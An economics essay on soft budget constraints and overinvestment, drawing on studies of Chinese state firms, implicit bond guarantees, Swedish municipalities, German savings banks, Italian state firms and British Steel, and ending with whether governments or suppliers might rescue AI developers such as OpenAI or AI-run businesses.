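State firms' average return is about 46 percentage points lower than private firms'. The gap shrinks to 11.8 points when Ding and colleagues control for differences in size, age, debt, cash flow, sales growth, industry and region. This smaller figure may understate the difference in efficiency, because efficient firms have more cash, so controlling for cash flow removes some of that difference.

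State firms had the lowest returns in the table but also invested the least, which fits poorly with the idea of investment hunger. Their returns may have been low because of factories built decades earlier. Both measures of returns divide a firm's income by all its capital, old and new, so neither can show whether the projects the firm started in 2005 were worthwhile.

In 2015, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Zheng Song found that the state firms that survived the restructuring had become more productive. Ding and colleagues' data also show returns to capital rising in the state sector as well as outside it. These findings are a further difficulty for the thesis, because state ownership evidently did not prevent firms from improving. Closing and selling so many small firms may have persuaded some of the remaining managers that failure could now have consequences. But a firm can improve quickly and still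 earn much less on its capital than its private competitors.

Guriev warns that comparisons of surviving firms can mislead. State-firm managers who expect a rescue can bid more for labour and capital, and they get further chances after a failure. Private firms must match the higher prices, which Guriev calls a "bailout tax", and those that fail disappear from the data. The surviving state firms can therefore end up larger and more profitable than the surviving private ones, even if private firms are better run on average.

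### Do private firms overinvest too?

Ding and colleagues also tried to measure overinvestment directly, as the amount by which a firm's investment rate exceeded the median for its industry. In the published version, Ding, Knight and Zhang (2019) also compared each firm's investment with the predicted best level for that firm. In both versions, they found some overinvestment among firms of every ownership type.

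The first of these measures would indicate overinvestment anywhere, because about half of all firms are above the median by definition. Some of those firms may have better opportunities. Ding and colleagues' findings about the causes are more useful.

Among private firms and those owned collectively by local communities, overinvestment was correlated with free cash flow, the cash left after a firm has funded all its worthwhile projects. The economist Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that managers with spare cash prefer to enlarge the firm rather than return the money to shareholders. His explanation does not require managers to expect a bailout. Debt limits this kind of overinvestment because interest payments leave managers less to spend and lenders monitor them.

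In the Chinese data, debt restrained overinvestment in private and collective firms but not in state-owned ones. Nor did it restrain firms affiliated with the central government or a province, regardless of who owned them. These findings are some of the best evidence for a soft budget constraint in China. They suggest that a firm's connection to a government that can support it matters more than who owns it, though the sample covers only the years before the 2008 crisis.

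### How an implicit guarantee lowers borrowing costs

An implicit guarantee is a lender's belief that the state will repay a borrower's debts even though no contract requires it to. Suppose a firm borrows 100 for a year for a project with a 90 per cent chance of success. If the project fails, the lender can recover only 40 by selling what is left. The lender could earn 3 per cent on government bonds, so it wants to get back 103 on average.

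If nobody would rescue the firm, the lender has to charge 10 per cent. It then receives 110 nine times in ten and 40 the tenth time, which averages 103. A lender who is certain that the state would repay can charge only 3 per cent, because it will get 103 whatever happens. For cases in between, let *s* be the probability of rescue that the lender expects and *R* the repayment it asks for. Then

(0.9 + 0.1*s*) × *R* + 0.1 × (1 − *s*) × 40 = 103.

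The firm will start any project that earns at least *R* when it succeeds. If *R* is lower, the firm will therefore also start worse projects, as the last column of the table shows.

| Probability of rescue | Interest rate | Average return on the worst project the firm would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 6.3% | −0.3% |
| 1 | 3% | −3.3% |

A firm without a guarantee would turn down a project that brings in 106 if it succeeds, because the firm would owe 110. A firm whose guarantee is certain would owe only 103 and keep 3 if the project succeeds. On average, the project brings in 99.4, less than it costs, while the firm gains 2.7 and the state pays 6.3.

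The manager in this example may overinvest even without expecting a rescue, because lenders who expect one charge a lower interest rate. A government could therefore convince every manager that it will not rescue firms and still get overinvestment if bond investors expect that it will.

A guarantee also gives lenders less reason to check whether a project is sound. If the guarantee were certain, the interest rate in the example would be 3 per cent even if the project had a fifty-fifty chance of failing. *Fact or fiction*, by Walker, Zhang and colleagues, found this pattern in bonds issued by local government financing vehicles, the companies through which Chinese local governments borrow for roads and other public works. The bonds, traded between 2010 and 2017, paid lower interest than other corporate bonds, and investors took much less account of each one's risks.

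In 2011, Qiao Liu and Alan Siu used data on more than 100,000 Chinese firms from 2000 to 2004 to estimate the return that firms behaved as if they had to earn on new capital. According to Ding and colleagues, this required return was much lower for state firms, and Liu and Siu attributed the difference to soft budget constraints.

Geng and Pan (2023), in *The SOE Premium and Government Support in China's Credit Market*, measured state firms' borrowing advantage from bond prices. Bank lending is larger, but its terms are mostly secret, while bond prices are public. They compared bonds of listed state and private firms that had the same credit rating and were similar in other respects. Before 2018, private firms usually paid about 0.2 percentage points more interest than state firms.

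That seems small beside the numbers in the example. But if rating agencies already give state firms higher ratings because they expect the state to help them, comparing bonds with the same rating leaves out part of the advantage.

### What happened when state firms defaulted

Until 2014 no company had defaulted in China's bond market, and investors paid little attention to a firm's finances beyond its rating. After the first default, by the private firm Chaori, they began to charge weaker firms higher interest rates. In 2015 Baoding Tianwei, which belonged to the central government, became the first state firm to default.

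*The Real Effects of Implicit Government Guarantee* (Jin, Wang and Zhang, 2023) compares state firms with similar private ones before and after the 2015 default. After the default, state firms reduced their annual investment by 2.4 per cent of their book assets relative to the private firms. Investors in new state-firm bonds also demanded stricter protection against default.

The cuts in investment came mainly from firms that were short of finance, some of which probably gave up good projects. But the cuts were larger where managers were more inclined to serve their own interests, and stock markets reacted better to state firms' acquisitions after 2015 than before. Both findings suggest that part of the lost investment had been overinvestment. State firms that borrowed from the large state banks hardly changed their behaviour.

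The default did not end the borrowing advantage. According to Geng and Pan, it remained fairly stable until early 2018 and then grew sharply:

| Quarter | Extra interest paid by private firms (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2018 | 0.28 |
| Second quarter of 2018 | 0.98 |
| Third quarter of 2019 (peak) | 1.54 |
| Second quarter of 2020 | 0.93 |

In April 2018 the government issued new rules for asset managers to contain lending outside the regular banks. The rules left corporate bonds with far fewer buyers. Firms have to sell new bonds to repay old ones that fall due, and when buyers are scarce they sell at a loss. The owners of a weak firm may decide to default rather than keep covering such losses. The prospect of state support makes default less likely, so that prospect is worth more when funding is scarce. On this account, the advantage of state firms could grow severalfold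 even if the government became no more willing to help them.

Geng and Pan tested their explanation against the simpler one that private firms had become weaker. A standard measure of default risk, based only on a firm's own assets and debts, did not explain the extra interest that private firms paid after early 2018. Controlling for it raised the average from 1.13 to 1.16 percentage points, whereas controlling for a measure that also included government support and the difficulty of selling bonds reduced it to 0.06. Geng and Pan partly fitted their model to the event by assuming that shocks to the bond market became twice as intense in 2018, but they assumed this for both state-owned and private firms.

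The change affected firms' profits as well as the bond market. Before 2018, private firms' quarterly return on assets was on average 0.55 percentage points higher than that of state firms. Afterwards the gap disappeared because private firms did much worse. The similarity in profits in 2019 therefore does not by itself show that state firms had caught up in efficiency.

#### The Yongcheng default

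In November 2020 Yongcheng Coal and Electricity, a large state-owned firm in Henan province, failed to repay a bond of 1 billion yuan (about 151 million dollars). A domestic rating agency had given it the highest rating the month before, as the business magazine Caixin reported in *Default by Henan Coal Mining Company Sends Tremors Across China* (2020). Other state firms soon called off bond sales. A manager at an investment fund told Caixin, in *State Firms Jettison Bond Issuance Plans After Peers Shocking Default* (2020), that financial institutions other than banks had practically stopped buying new bonds.

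Li and Zhang (2024), in *The Implicit Government Guarantee as a Spillover Channel*, explain why such a small default could have such a wide effect. Investors saw that the province had not rescued Yongcheng, but could not tell whether this case was an exception or policy had changed.

Suppose investors think it 90 per cent likely that provinces still rescue nine failing firms in ten, and 10 per cent likely that they have switched to rescuing only one in ten. Investors then put the chance that a failing firm will be rescued at 0.82. Now one province lets a firm default. The chance of this was 10 per cent under the old policy and 90 per cent under the new one, so investors now consider the two policies equally likely. The expected chance of rescue falls to 0.5 for every state firm. In the loan example, the interest rate would rise from 4.2 to 6.3 per cent, although nothing had changed at the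 other firms.

Li and Zhang compared bonds of local state firms in provinces with weak and strong public finances from late October to late November 2020. After the default, interest rates on these bonds rose by about half a percentage point more in the provinces with weak finances. The effect came from bonds that investors already considered risky, which are the ones that depend on a guarantee. The gap kept widening for several months, so it was not just a brief panic. The Chaori and Baoding Tianwei defaults had not opened a similar gap between provinces, as one would expect, since neither firm belonged to a local government.

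These figures show that investors stopped treating all provinces alike, but they do not show how much of the guarantee survived overall. The research group MacroPolo argued that the guarantee's foundation was intact, because bank lending provided about five times as much local finance as bonds did. This agrees with the finding that customers of the big state banks had barely reacted in 2015.

### Other reasons for high investment

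Low interest rates raise investment even by firms that expect no rescue, and several economists have used them to explain China's investment boom. Ding and colleagues, however, describe private firms that paid high interest on rationed loans and relied on retained profits and informal lenders, while the major banks lent to state firms below the competitive rate. A generally low interest rate cannot explain a difference between state and private bonds traded in the same market.

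Managers of state firms often had to meet growth targets to earn more pay and win promotion within the party's system of appointments, and local officials also competed over economic growth. These pressures would make managers want to expand even under a hard budget, so it is difficult to distinguish their effect from that of expected rescues in ordinary data. The 2015 default changed lenders' beliefs about rescue but not how the party promoted people, and investment fell afterward, which helps to separate the two effects. They probably reinforced each other, because managers wanted to expand for the private benefit of promotion and guarantees let them borrow the money to do it.

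Some of the increase in investment was a deliberate effort to stabilize demand. When the world economy slumped in 2008, the Chinese government launched a stimulus of four trillion yuan and channelled much of the money through state firms and local infrastructure projects. VoxChina's *The Dark Side of the Chinese Fiscal Stimulus* reports that the growth rate of fixed investment nearly doubled in 2009, and that investment accounted for almost 90 per cent of that year's economic growth. A government trying to prevent mass unemployment may reasonably accept projects with low financial returns, since the workers and machines they use might otherwise be idle.

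In *Credit Allocation Under Economic Stimulus*, Cong, Gao and colleagues (2019) matched loan records from China's nineteen largest banks with data on manufacturing firms to study who received the stimulus credit. It went disproportionately to state-owned firms and to firms that earned less on their capital. Before 2008, capital had been moving towards private firms, and the stimulus reversed this. In a 2016 version of the paper, they attributed the reversal to implicit guarantees, which matter more to a bank when it fears that many borrowers will fail. Geng and Pan applied much the same reasoning to 2018.

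Ho, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Distortion in Credit Allocation*, disagree that banks favoured state firms because they thought them safer. If that were the reason, one would expect banks to favour state firms in bankers' acceptances as well as in loans. In a bankers' acceptance, a bank promises to pay a firm's bill at a later date, and the government regulates these less closely than loans. Ho and colleagues found no similar distortion in them, and conclude that government directives weakened the state banks' control of credit risk.

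If they are right, some of the bad loans in 2009 and 2010 were made because the state, which owned the banks, ordered the lending, rather than because anyone expected a rescue. Firms that invested because officials pressed loans on them were not necessarily counting on anyone to cover their losses. However, managers who had seen this lending might well have expected more of it in the next recession, so a single order to lend can soften budget constraints later.

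### Zombie firms and excess capacity

Like Japan, China has had zombie firms that banks kept alive. According to research that Ding and colleagues cite, Chinese banks had to keep unprofitable state firms going during the reforms, and many of those firms were in industries that could not have survived in an open market.

Keeping such firms open can leave an industry with excess capacity, or more plant than it can use. Suppose five steel mills can each make 100 tonnes a day and customers want 400. If the mill with the highest costs has a hard budget, it closes and the other four work at full capacity. If its city keeps it open, all five may run at 80 tonnes. The other four then lose a fifth of their sales, and lower prices may leave one of them needing help too.

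In 2005, according to European Chamber figures that Ding and colleagues reproduce, excess capacity was 34 per cent in steel, 46 per cent in aluminium, 73 per cent in calcium carbide, 84 per cent in ferroalloys and 88 per cent in containers. State firms dominated many of the heavy industries with excess capacity. Yet when Ding and colleagues compared ten broad industrial groups, the groups that invested most were also among the most efficient, and overinvestment did not appear to be concentrated in heavy industry.

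Excess capacity does not prove that firms had soft budgets when they built it, because several private firms can each build a factory for the same customers, each expecting to win them. Soft budgets better explain why the surplus lasts, because they allow firms that ought to close to stay open.

State credit can harm private competitors. *Government Credit, a Double-Edged Sword* examines industrial loans by the China Development Bank, a state-owned lender, using the timing of changes in city leadership to isolate the loans' effect. It finds that each extra dollar lent to state firms reduced the assets of private firms in the same industry by 20 cents on average. But private firms expanded in industries that bought from the state firms and in places where the bank financed infrastructure. A steelworks that loses money can therefore still benefit the carmakers it supplies, so its losses alone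 would overstate the waste.

### Official measures

The Chinese government has often tried to restrain investment and borrowing. It tightened credit and public spending from August 2003 to October 2004, and the average investment rate in the data of Ding and colleagues fell from 15.1 per cent in 2000 to 4.3 per cent in 2004. Such general tightening slows every firm that depends on credit, whether or not its projects are good.

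Later measures targeted debt and guarantees. A tax reform in 1994 had left local governments with large duties and too little revenue, and the law restricted their direct borrowing, so they borrowed through companies known as financing vehicles. The central government forbade local governments to guarantee these companies' debts from their budgets. In 2014 it gave them an official way to issue bonds, a policy known as "opening the front door and blocking the side door". Li and Zhang note that the official bonds were strictly limited and that local governments kept relying heavily on the vehicles.

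In 2016 and 2017 the government made state firms reduce their debts. The 2018 rules on asset managers then made credit scarcer overall and hurt private firms most. From November 2018 the government promised private firms more support, but their disadvantage in the bond market kept growing for most of the following year. Restricting credit while lenders still expect bailouts leads them to choose the borrowers with the strongest backers.

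Li and Zhang recommend that local governments explain clearly how they decide on rescues, so that one default does not alarm investors in every other state firm. This would reduce panic, but it would harden budgets only if the stated criteria excluded most firms. A province that published a list of firms it would always save, for example, would make its implicit guarantee of those firms almost explicit.

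## State-backed organizations in mixed economies

State ownership can lead to bad investment even if nobody expects a rescue. Ministers may appoint managers for their loyalty or press a firm to build a plant where they need votes, and no private owner loses money if the project fails. To isolate the effect of an expected rescue, researchers need cases in which the chance of rescue changes but the owner stays the same. The two studies that come closest, on Swedish municipalities and German savings banks, measure debt and risk-taking rather than overinvestment, so they test only part of the argument.

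### Debt in Swedish municipalities

Between 1979 and 1992 the Swedish central government made 1,408 discretionary transfers to local governments. Pettersson-Lidbom (2010), in *Dynamic Commitment and the Soft Budget Constraint*, used these transfers to estimate how much more a municipality borrows when it expects help. Going from a hard to a soft budget constraint raised a municipality's debt by more than 20 per cent on average, an increase equal to about 3.5 per cent of its residents' total income.

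Researchers can infer what help a council expects from how often the government has rescued it and other councils, but they then have to assume that past rescues affect debt only by changing expectations. This assumption might not hold for a town with a shrinking population, which might need repeated rescues and also borrow heavily for reasons unrelated to expecting another. Earlier estimates for 1974 to 1992, which used this method, put the increase in debt at only 6 to 10 per cent. The direction of the effect therefore seems more certain than its size.

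The terms of a rescue also matter. *Assist or desist?* examines grants to 36 Swedish municipalities in financial trouble, which had to cut costs and balance their budgets before receiving any money. It compares each municipality's later spending on services with an estimate of what it would have spent without the programme, and finds that the grants did not erode discipline. A council that has to make painful cuts first gains much less from overspending, just as a chief executive who expects to be fired gains little from a bank's rescue.

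Higher debt doesn't show that a council wasted the money it borrowed. It may have borrowed to build a school that was worth its full cost, or to pay wages, which is not investment.

### German savings banks

Local governments own Germany's savings banks, which lend mainly to households and to small and medium-sized firms. Until 2001, public guarantees meant that these banks could not become insolvent. Private banks complained that this was an unfair advantage, and the European Union brought a legal case that led to a decision on 17 July 2001 to remove the guarantees. Local governments kept the banks, which makes it unusually easy to separate the effects of the guarantees from those of ownership. The banks could still issue some guaranteed debt until July 2005, so their behaviour in the first few years after the decision mostly reflected what they expected to happen.

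*The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2010) studied 452 savings banks and 87,702 of their business customers from 1996 to 2006. The paper rated each customer with a Z-score, a weighted sum of five ratios from its accounts, such as profit to assets. A higher score means the firm is less likely to fail.

After 2001 the average borrower's Z-score was 7.5 per cent higher, allowing for local economic conditions and differences between banks. The average loan was 17.2 per cent smaller, and borrowers paid 0.46 percentage points more interest even though they were safer. The banks had dropped some of their riskiest customers and become stricter with new ones.

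If the guarantees had encouraged risk-taking, the banks that had taken the most risk should have changed the most. Gropp and colleagues therefore divided the banks by how risky their borrowers had been before 2001. These are the average changes, before any adjustment for other influences:

| Change after 2001 | Banks with riskier borrowers | Banks with safer borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers' Z-score | +0.29 | +0.08 |
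| Loan size | −€106,000 | −€59,000 |
| Interest above the risk-free rate (percentage points) | +1.32 | +0.80 |

The riskier banks changed more on all three measures, although the difference in loan size could be due to chance.

A comparison with 877 other German banks, which had never had these guarantees, gave a similar result. Germany's recession in 2002 and 2003 should have made lending riskier for all German banks. The other banks moved closer to insolvency after 2001, while the savings banks moved further away from it. However, the other banks had been much safer to begin with and the two groups ended up about level, so some of the change might have happened anyway.

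Lenders also noticed the decision. In the weeks around the announcement, the extra interest on savings banks' bonds over risk-free bonds rose from 0.45 to 0.51 percentage points, while it barely changed for other banks. Higher borrowing costs alone could make a bank lend less and charge more. That would still be an effect of expected rescue, but it would work through the bank's lenders, as with Chinese state firms' bonds, rather than through its managers.

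In theory, a state guarantee can either increase or reduce a bank's risk-taking. It gives the bank less reason to avoid losses, but it also raises the value of the bank's future profits, because the bank can borrow cheaply for as long as it survives. Suppose a bank can take a gamble that is equally likely to earn it 30 or to close it. If guaranteed borrowing makes its future profits worth 40, the gamble loses 5 on average and the bank should refuse. If the guarantee ends and future profits are worth only 20, the gamble gains 5 on average and the bank should accept.

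*Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline* concludes that savings banks took more risk after 2001. It argues that removing the public guarantees raised costs at the Landesbanken, the regional state banks that the savings banks partly own, and that the Landesbanken passed the increase on to the savings banks. If so, savings banks should have taken the most risk where rating agencies had downgraded the Landesbank most severely, but Gropp and colleagues found safer borrowers in those regions. This favours their reading, though some caution is warranted because the two studies disagree about the direction of the effect.

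Even if Gropp and colleagues are right, their result does not measure overinvestment, because a Z-score indicates how likely a borrower is to fail rather than whether its projects are worth their cost. By turning away risky customers, the savings banks may have stopped some promising projects as well as some wasteful ones.

### Italian state firms before and after 1987

Italy provides a more direct test because economists could observe how much state-owned manufacturers invested. Bertero and Rondi (2000) argue in *Investment, Cash Flow and Managerial Discretion in State-Owned Firms* that these firms' budgets were soft in the 1970s and most of the 1980s and hardened in 1987. The European Community was pressing Italy to reduce state aid, and Italy later had to control its deficit to qualify for monetary union. The state's spending on recapitalizing its firms fell from 1.08 per cent of GDP in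 1983 to 0.09 per cent in 1987. State firms began to close plants and dismiss managers for the first time.

Bertero and Rondi studied how investment varied with cash flow at 150 state-owned manufacturers from 1977 to 1993, allowing for the growth of each firm's sales and of its industry. From 1977 to 1987, an extra 100 lire of cash flow was associated with 7.7 lire of extra investment. From 1988 to 1993, they found no reliable link.

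Investment may rise with a firm's cash for two reasons. Firms that find it hard to borrow must wait until they have cash, so they may invest too little. Alternatively, managers may spend spare cash on enlarging the firm, as Jensen argued, and so invest too much. Bertero and Rondi favour the second explanation for the years when budget constraints were soft, because state firms could get grants and guaranteed loans and had little need to wait for cash. They think managers and politicians used the money for projects that won votes.

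A firm sure of unlimited support should not need to consider its cash when it invests, so a link between cash and investment would be a sign of a hard budget. Bertero and Rondi's reading still makes sense if budgets were only partly soft, since managers could spend the firm's own cash at once but had to lobby for more. But the test depends on this interpretation, and other economists could interpret the same data differently.

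The statistical evidence is also rather weak. The difference between the two periods has a *t*-statistic of 1.6, below the usual threshold of 2. The link in the soft years appeared in most of the alternative models Bertero and Rondi tried, but in one the estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant.

Investment did not fall overall either. The median state firm invested 8.4 per cent of its capital a year in the soft period and 9.3 per cent in the hard one. The clearest change was among the heaviest investors during recessions. In 1981 and 1982, a quarter of state firms invested more than 19.7 per cent of their capital. In the recession of 1990 to 1993, that threshold fell to 13.3 per cent. Among private firms it fell much less, from 15.0 to 13.2 per cent. State firms had stopped investing heavily in recessions. The government had wanted them to invest heavily then to protect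 jobs, so some of that investment may have been worthwhile.

### Ownership and investment in other countries

Studies that compare firms with different owners cover far more countries, but they cannot as easily separate the effect of expected rescue from the other effects of state ownership. In *Investment behavior and ownership structures in Ukraine*, Mykhayliv and Zauner (2013) studied large Ukrainian firms from 2003 to 2007 and found evidence of soft budget constraints, but also found that government ownership reduced investment.

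Mykhayliv and Zauner (2016), in *The Impact of Ownership on Companies' Investment Rates in Ukraine*, associated soft budgets with ownership by the state or insiders, and hard budgets with ownership by foreigners or financial companies. Yet investment was lower under state, foreign and financial owners. A firm's investment rate is therefore a poor measure of how soft its budget is. China's state firms also invested less than private ones while earning lower returns. A government with little money may keep a firm operating without funding new plants, so investment hunger may not lead to investment.

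In *Does it matter who owns firms?*, Estrin, Hanousek and Shamshur (2024) compared firms in 24 European countries from 2001 to 2018, each with more than 95 per cent of its shares held by a single family, institution, company or state. The family firms had higher gross investment, which is another reason not to equate state ownership with high investment.

The more important question is whether money goes to the right projects. Chen, El Ghoul and colleagues (2017), in *Do state and foreign ownership affect investment efficiency?*, examined newly privatized firms in 64 countries. They used Tobin's Q, which compares a firm's market value with the cost of replacing its assets. If investors value a firm at 150 and its assets would cost 100 to replace, they expect it to use capital well and it should probably expand, but if they value it at 70, it probably should not.

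Chen and colleagues found that privatized firms' investment followed their investment opportunities less closely when the government kept a larger stake, and more closely when foreign institutions held a larger stake. This is good evidence that state owners allocate capital less efficiently, but not that they overinvest, because a firm that ignores its opportunities may pass up good projects as well as fund bad ones. The study also doesn't track the same firms from before privatization, so the result may partly reflect governments keeping larger stakes in firms that were already harder to run well.

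Investors will pay more for shares in a firm that they expect the state to rescue, so its Tobin's Q can be high even if its projects are poor. A firm that invested in line with this high Q would overinvest and still look efficient in the data.

### British Steel's expansion plan

The British Steel Corporation shows how hard it can be to distinguish the effects of a soft budget from an honest mistake. According to Tata Steel's *History of British Steel*, the government nationalised about 90 per cent of British steelmaking in 1967 and formed the corporation from fourteen companies. Many of its works were small and out of date.

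The British Steel Corporation wanted to grow quickly. In 1971 its target was 35 million tons of steel a year by 1975 and 43 million by 1980, as an MP recalled in Parliament (Hansard, *Steel industry*). The Treasury resisted, and The Spectator (1973) reported that after more than a year of in-fighting the government had cut the figure to 28 million, little more than the corporation was already producing.

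In May 1972 the minister for industry, Tom Boardman, told Parliament that the corporation had approval to invest £265 million that year, compared with about £80 million in 1969–70 (Hansard, 1972). The largest share went to Scunthorpe, where planned spending over four years was £250 million.

The government then dropped the limit of 28 million tons and approved a ten-year plan costing £3,000 million. Neither the government nor the Labour opposition argued for a smaller steel industry. Labour's motion, also in Hansard, called for a policy that would allow investment up to the full 43 million tons.

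Boardman gave the planned increases in capacity by region in March 1973, in an answer that Hansard (1973) reproduces:

| Region | Net increase by 1983 (million tonnes a year) |
|---|---|
| Scotland | Up to 1 |
| Wales | 1 to 2 |
| Yorkshire and Humberside | About 2 |
| Northern Region | 6 or more |

Together these come to roughly 9 to 11 million tonnes, so the corporation would have had to sell about a third more steel than in the early 1970s to keep its works busy. Boardman called the plan flexible and said the actual increases would depend on the market. The plan also included closing old works. According to Hansard, employment was to fall by some 50,000, to 180,000.

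Demand collapsed in 1975 and did not recover as the planners had assumed it would. The corporation lost money every year for the next decade, and the government covered the losses. Labour, which had returned to office in 1974, reviewed the planned closures and postponed several, so old works stayed open while new plant was under construction. The government gave up the expansion targets in 1978, but the corporation had already built part of the new capacity, including a very large blast furnace at Redcar on Teesside, which began operating in 1979.

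Margaret Thatcher's government, elected in 1979, announced that it would not pay for the British Steel Corporation's operating losses after March 1980. The corporation lost about £1.8 billion in the year to that date, including the cost of closures and written-off plant. It ended steelmaking at Consett, Corby and Shotton in 1980 and planned to cut its capacity to about 15 million tonnes, roughly half its 1973 level. But the government kept covering losses for several years after the deadline. The corporation returned to profit in the mid-1980s, around the time European rules required governments to stop aiding steelmakers, and the state sold it in 1988.

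#### Softness or a bad forecast?

Private steelmakers made the same mistake about demand. The World Socialist Movement's *The world steel crisis* describes companies in Japan, America and Europe planning massive expansions because they believed the boom would continue. The source is partisan, but nobody disputes that the slump of 1975 left steelmakers around the world with too much plant. Overinvestment should be judged by what planners could have expected at the start, so the fact that most of the industry made the same mistaken forecast is a fairly good defence of the 1973 plan.

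The defence is incomplete because some private steelmakers in Europe could also hope for state help, and several got it when the slump came. Their forecasts therefore do not show what firms with hard budgets would have done. The corporation's request for 43 million tons also resembles investment hunger, with the Treasury rationing capital as planners had to. But managers with a hard budget might have asked for as much if they believed their own forecast, and there is little evidence in the parliamentary record of whether the corporation's managers were counting on a rescue in 1973.

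The soft budget constraint explains the years after 1975 much better than it explains the original plan. A private company without a backer could not have lost money for a decade while keeping old works open and finishing new ones. But ministers shared the responsibility, since they had delayed closures the corporation wanted. Most of the original plan therefore looks like a bad forecast, and the soft budget constraint made the mistake last longer and cost more.

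#### The 2025 intervention

In 2025 the British government rescued British Steel by taking control of it, although the company by then belonged to the Chinese firm Jingye. In March 2026 a peer citing the National Audit Office told the House of Lords that taxpayers were paying the company £1.28 million a day (Hansard, *UK Steel Strategy*, 2026). At that rate the support costs about £470 million a year. The peer called the intervention an emergency nationalization, but a minister told the Commons that the government was still working with the owner on the site's future, according to Hansard.

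The government opposed closure even though the steelworks had a foreign private owner, because it wanted to maintain steel supplies during a move from blast furnaces to electric ones. The payments kept an existing works running, so they are evidence of rescue rather than overinvestment. They may still affect later investment, because the next operator will know that the government intervened in 2025.

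### State firms that invested with discipline

Italy's history suggests that state-owned firms do not always have soft budgets. The Institute for Industrial Reconstruction (IRI) was set up in the 1930s to rescue failing banks and the manufacturers they owned. Bertero and Rondi write that IRI and the other state holding companies were largely profitable until the end of the 1960s, and cite British scholars who admired how the companies were managed and thought they had strengthened competition.

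Several rules helped. The firms were ordinary joint-stock companies under private commercial law, kept their accounts as private companies did, and competed with private firms. Some also had private shareholders. Managers came from outside politics and could concentrate on profit and efficiency. When the government wanted a firm to pursue other goals, parliament decided the policy, provided the money and limited how far the firm could pursue profit. If parliament fixed the sum in advance, the budget constraint stayed hard, as it did with the subsidy to the rural railway line.

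State firms lost their discipline in the 1970s, although most of the legal structure survived. Political parties began to divide the top jobs among themselves and to influence where firms built new plants. A 1977 law let state firms estimate what their non-commercial duties had cost them and reclaim the money from the Treasury. Firms abused the procedure, as the policy-burden theory predicts. Company law was evidently not enough to maintain discipline without independent managers and a limit on what the state would pay.

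IRI's early record may make its rules look better than they were. Italy grew very fast after the war, and many investments pay off in a boom. IRI's profits are also little evidence of whether its managers expected a rescue, which would have been natural since IRI itself began as a rescue.

German savings banks are a later example. Their pre-tax return on equity averaged 12.8 per cent between 1996 and 2006, a period that includes years with and without state guarantees, compared with 12.1 per cent for commercial banks of similar size in continental Europe. If Gropp and colleagues are right, the savings banks became more careful after 2001 without a change of owner. As in Italy after 1987, the pressure came from European rules, which a national government could not set aside as easily as its own promises. Such rules are one answer to the commitment problem, but they work only while the outside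 body is willing to enforce them.

New Zealand tried to impose financial discipline on state firms through domestic law. Its State-Owned Enterprises Act of 1986 requires them to be as profitable and efficient as comparable private businesses. If the government wants a firm to provide an unprofitable service, it has to agree on a price with the firm. The law did not prevent bad investments. Solid Energy, a state-owned coal company, expanded when coal was expensive and got into serious financial trouble when prices fell. The government helped it in 2013 but then refused to put in more money, and the company went into administration in 2015.

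## Who might rescue AI developers and AI-run businesses

AI developers, the companies that train and supply AI models, order computing power years before they know what it will earn. OpenAI lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025 and had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion over eight years, as US senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to its chief executive, Sam Altman.

A company's budget constraint is soft only if the company or its lenders expect somebody else to pay once its investors lose confidence. Losses of this size do not make the constraint soft, because investors who buy shares knowing that a company will lose money for years are risking their own money.

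Warren calculated that OpenAI could earn $1.1 trillion from 2028 to 2033 if it met its own targets, $300 billion less than its commitments. The calculation omits the $90 billion of revenue that OpenAI expected in 2026 and 2027, as well as wages and other costs. Even a more careful estimate would show only how much money OpenAI needs from others, and new shareholders might provide all of it.

### What each supporter would lose by refusing

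A government would have a reason to rescue a large developer, because letting it fail could lose jobs, technology that government agencies use, and ground in the competition with other countries. Semafor's *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who reasoned that a government would naturally end up providing public money if it believed its survival depended on beating China in AI. David Sacks, then the Trump administration's AI adviser, took the opposite view, writing that the United States had at least five major developers and that if one failed, others would take its place.

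Sacks's argument is fairly strong when a single developer fails. Its competitors can buy its data centres and hire its staff, so the country loses much less than it would if its only power company closed. But developers raise money from many of the same investors and buy from the same suppliers. If investors lost confidence in all of them at once, the competitors might not have the money to take over a failed developer's data centres and staff.

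If an AI developer failed, its chip or cloud supplier would lose a customer, and perhaps the value of its shares in that customer. Suppose a supplier sells chips for 100 that cost it 40 to make, and a developer cannot pay for its next order. The supplier can invest 100 in the developer, which spends the money on the chips. The supplier gets its 100 back, so it has in effect paid 40, the cost of making the chips, for new shares in the developer. It gains if those shares are worth more than 40. A supplier with high profit margins can therefore keep a weak customer going quite cheaply.

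If chips are scarce, however, and another customer would pay 100 for the same chips, the supplier should invest only if the shares are worth at least 100. Competition from other buyers then disciplines the developer, much as new projects discipline an old one that needs a second loan. A slump in demand would remove this discipline just when developers were most likely to need help.

By January 2026, several of OpenAI's suppliers had invested in it or borrowed on its behalf. According to Warren, Microsoft owned about 27 per cent of OpenAI, which had agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud computing. The chipmaker Nvidia planned to invest $100 billion gradually, and OpenAI agreed to buy at least 10 gigawatts of computing power from it. OpenAI had also agreed to buy $300 billion of cloud computing from Oracle. OpenAI's partners had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centres for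 it, so they owed much of the debt behind its expansion.

None of this obliges a supplier to cover OpenAI's losses, but a cloud company with a half-finished data centre and one large customer has a strong reason to accept late payment, as many Hungarian suppliers did around 1990. How long it can wait depends on its finances. Microsoft could wait for years, but a partner that had borrowed heavily might soon need help itself. If that partner asked the government for help, taxpayers could end up supporting OpenAI even though no official had decided to do so.

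A developer may also become a supporter of someone else's business if its model runs that business. In an AI-run organization, AI systems make most of the spending and investment decisions, and the organization pays the developer for using its model. Suppose an AI-run wholesaler owes the developer 10 million a year for computing that costs the developer 4 million to provide. If the wholesaler can pay only 5 million, the developer does better by waiving the rest than by losing the customer.

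The developer might also want to avoid bad publicity if people would blame its model for the failure. But it could have thousands of such customers, and if it waived one bill, others would ask for the same. So far, developers have mostly backed small experiments, such as shops run by their models, where they would lose little if the business closed. There is no record yet of a developer rescuing a large AI-run business.

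### The dispute over a federal backstop

OpenAI had asked for several kinds of federal help before November 2025. PYMNTS reports that a September white paper recommended loan guarantees to help AI companies buy American-made chips. In October, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2025), asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. He also proposed grants, loans or loan guarantees for manufacturers, including makers of transformers and other electricity grid equipment.

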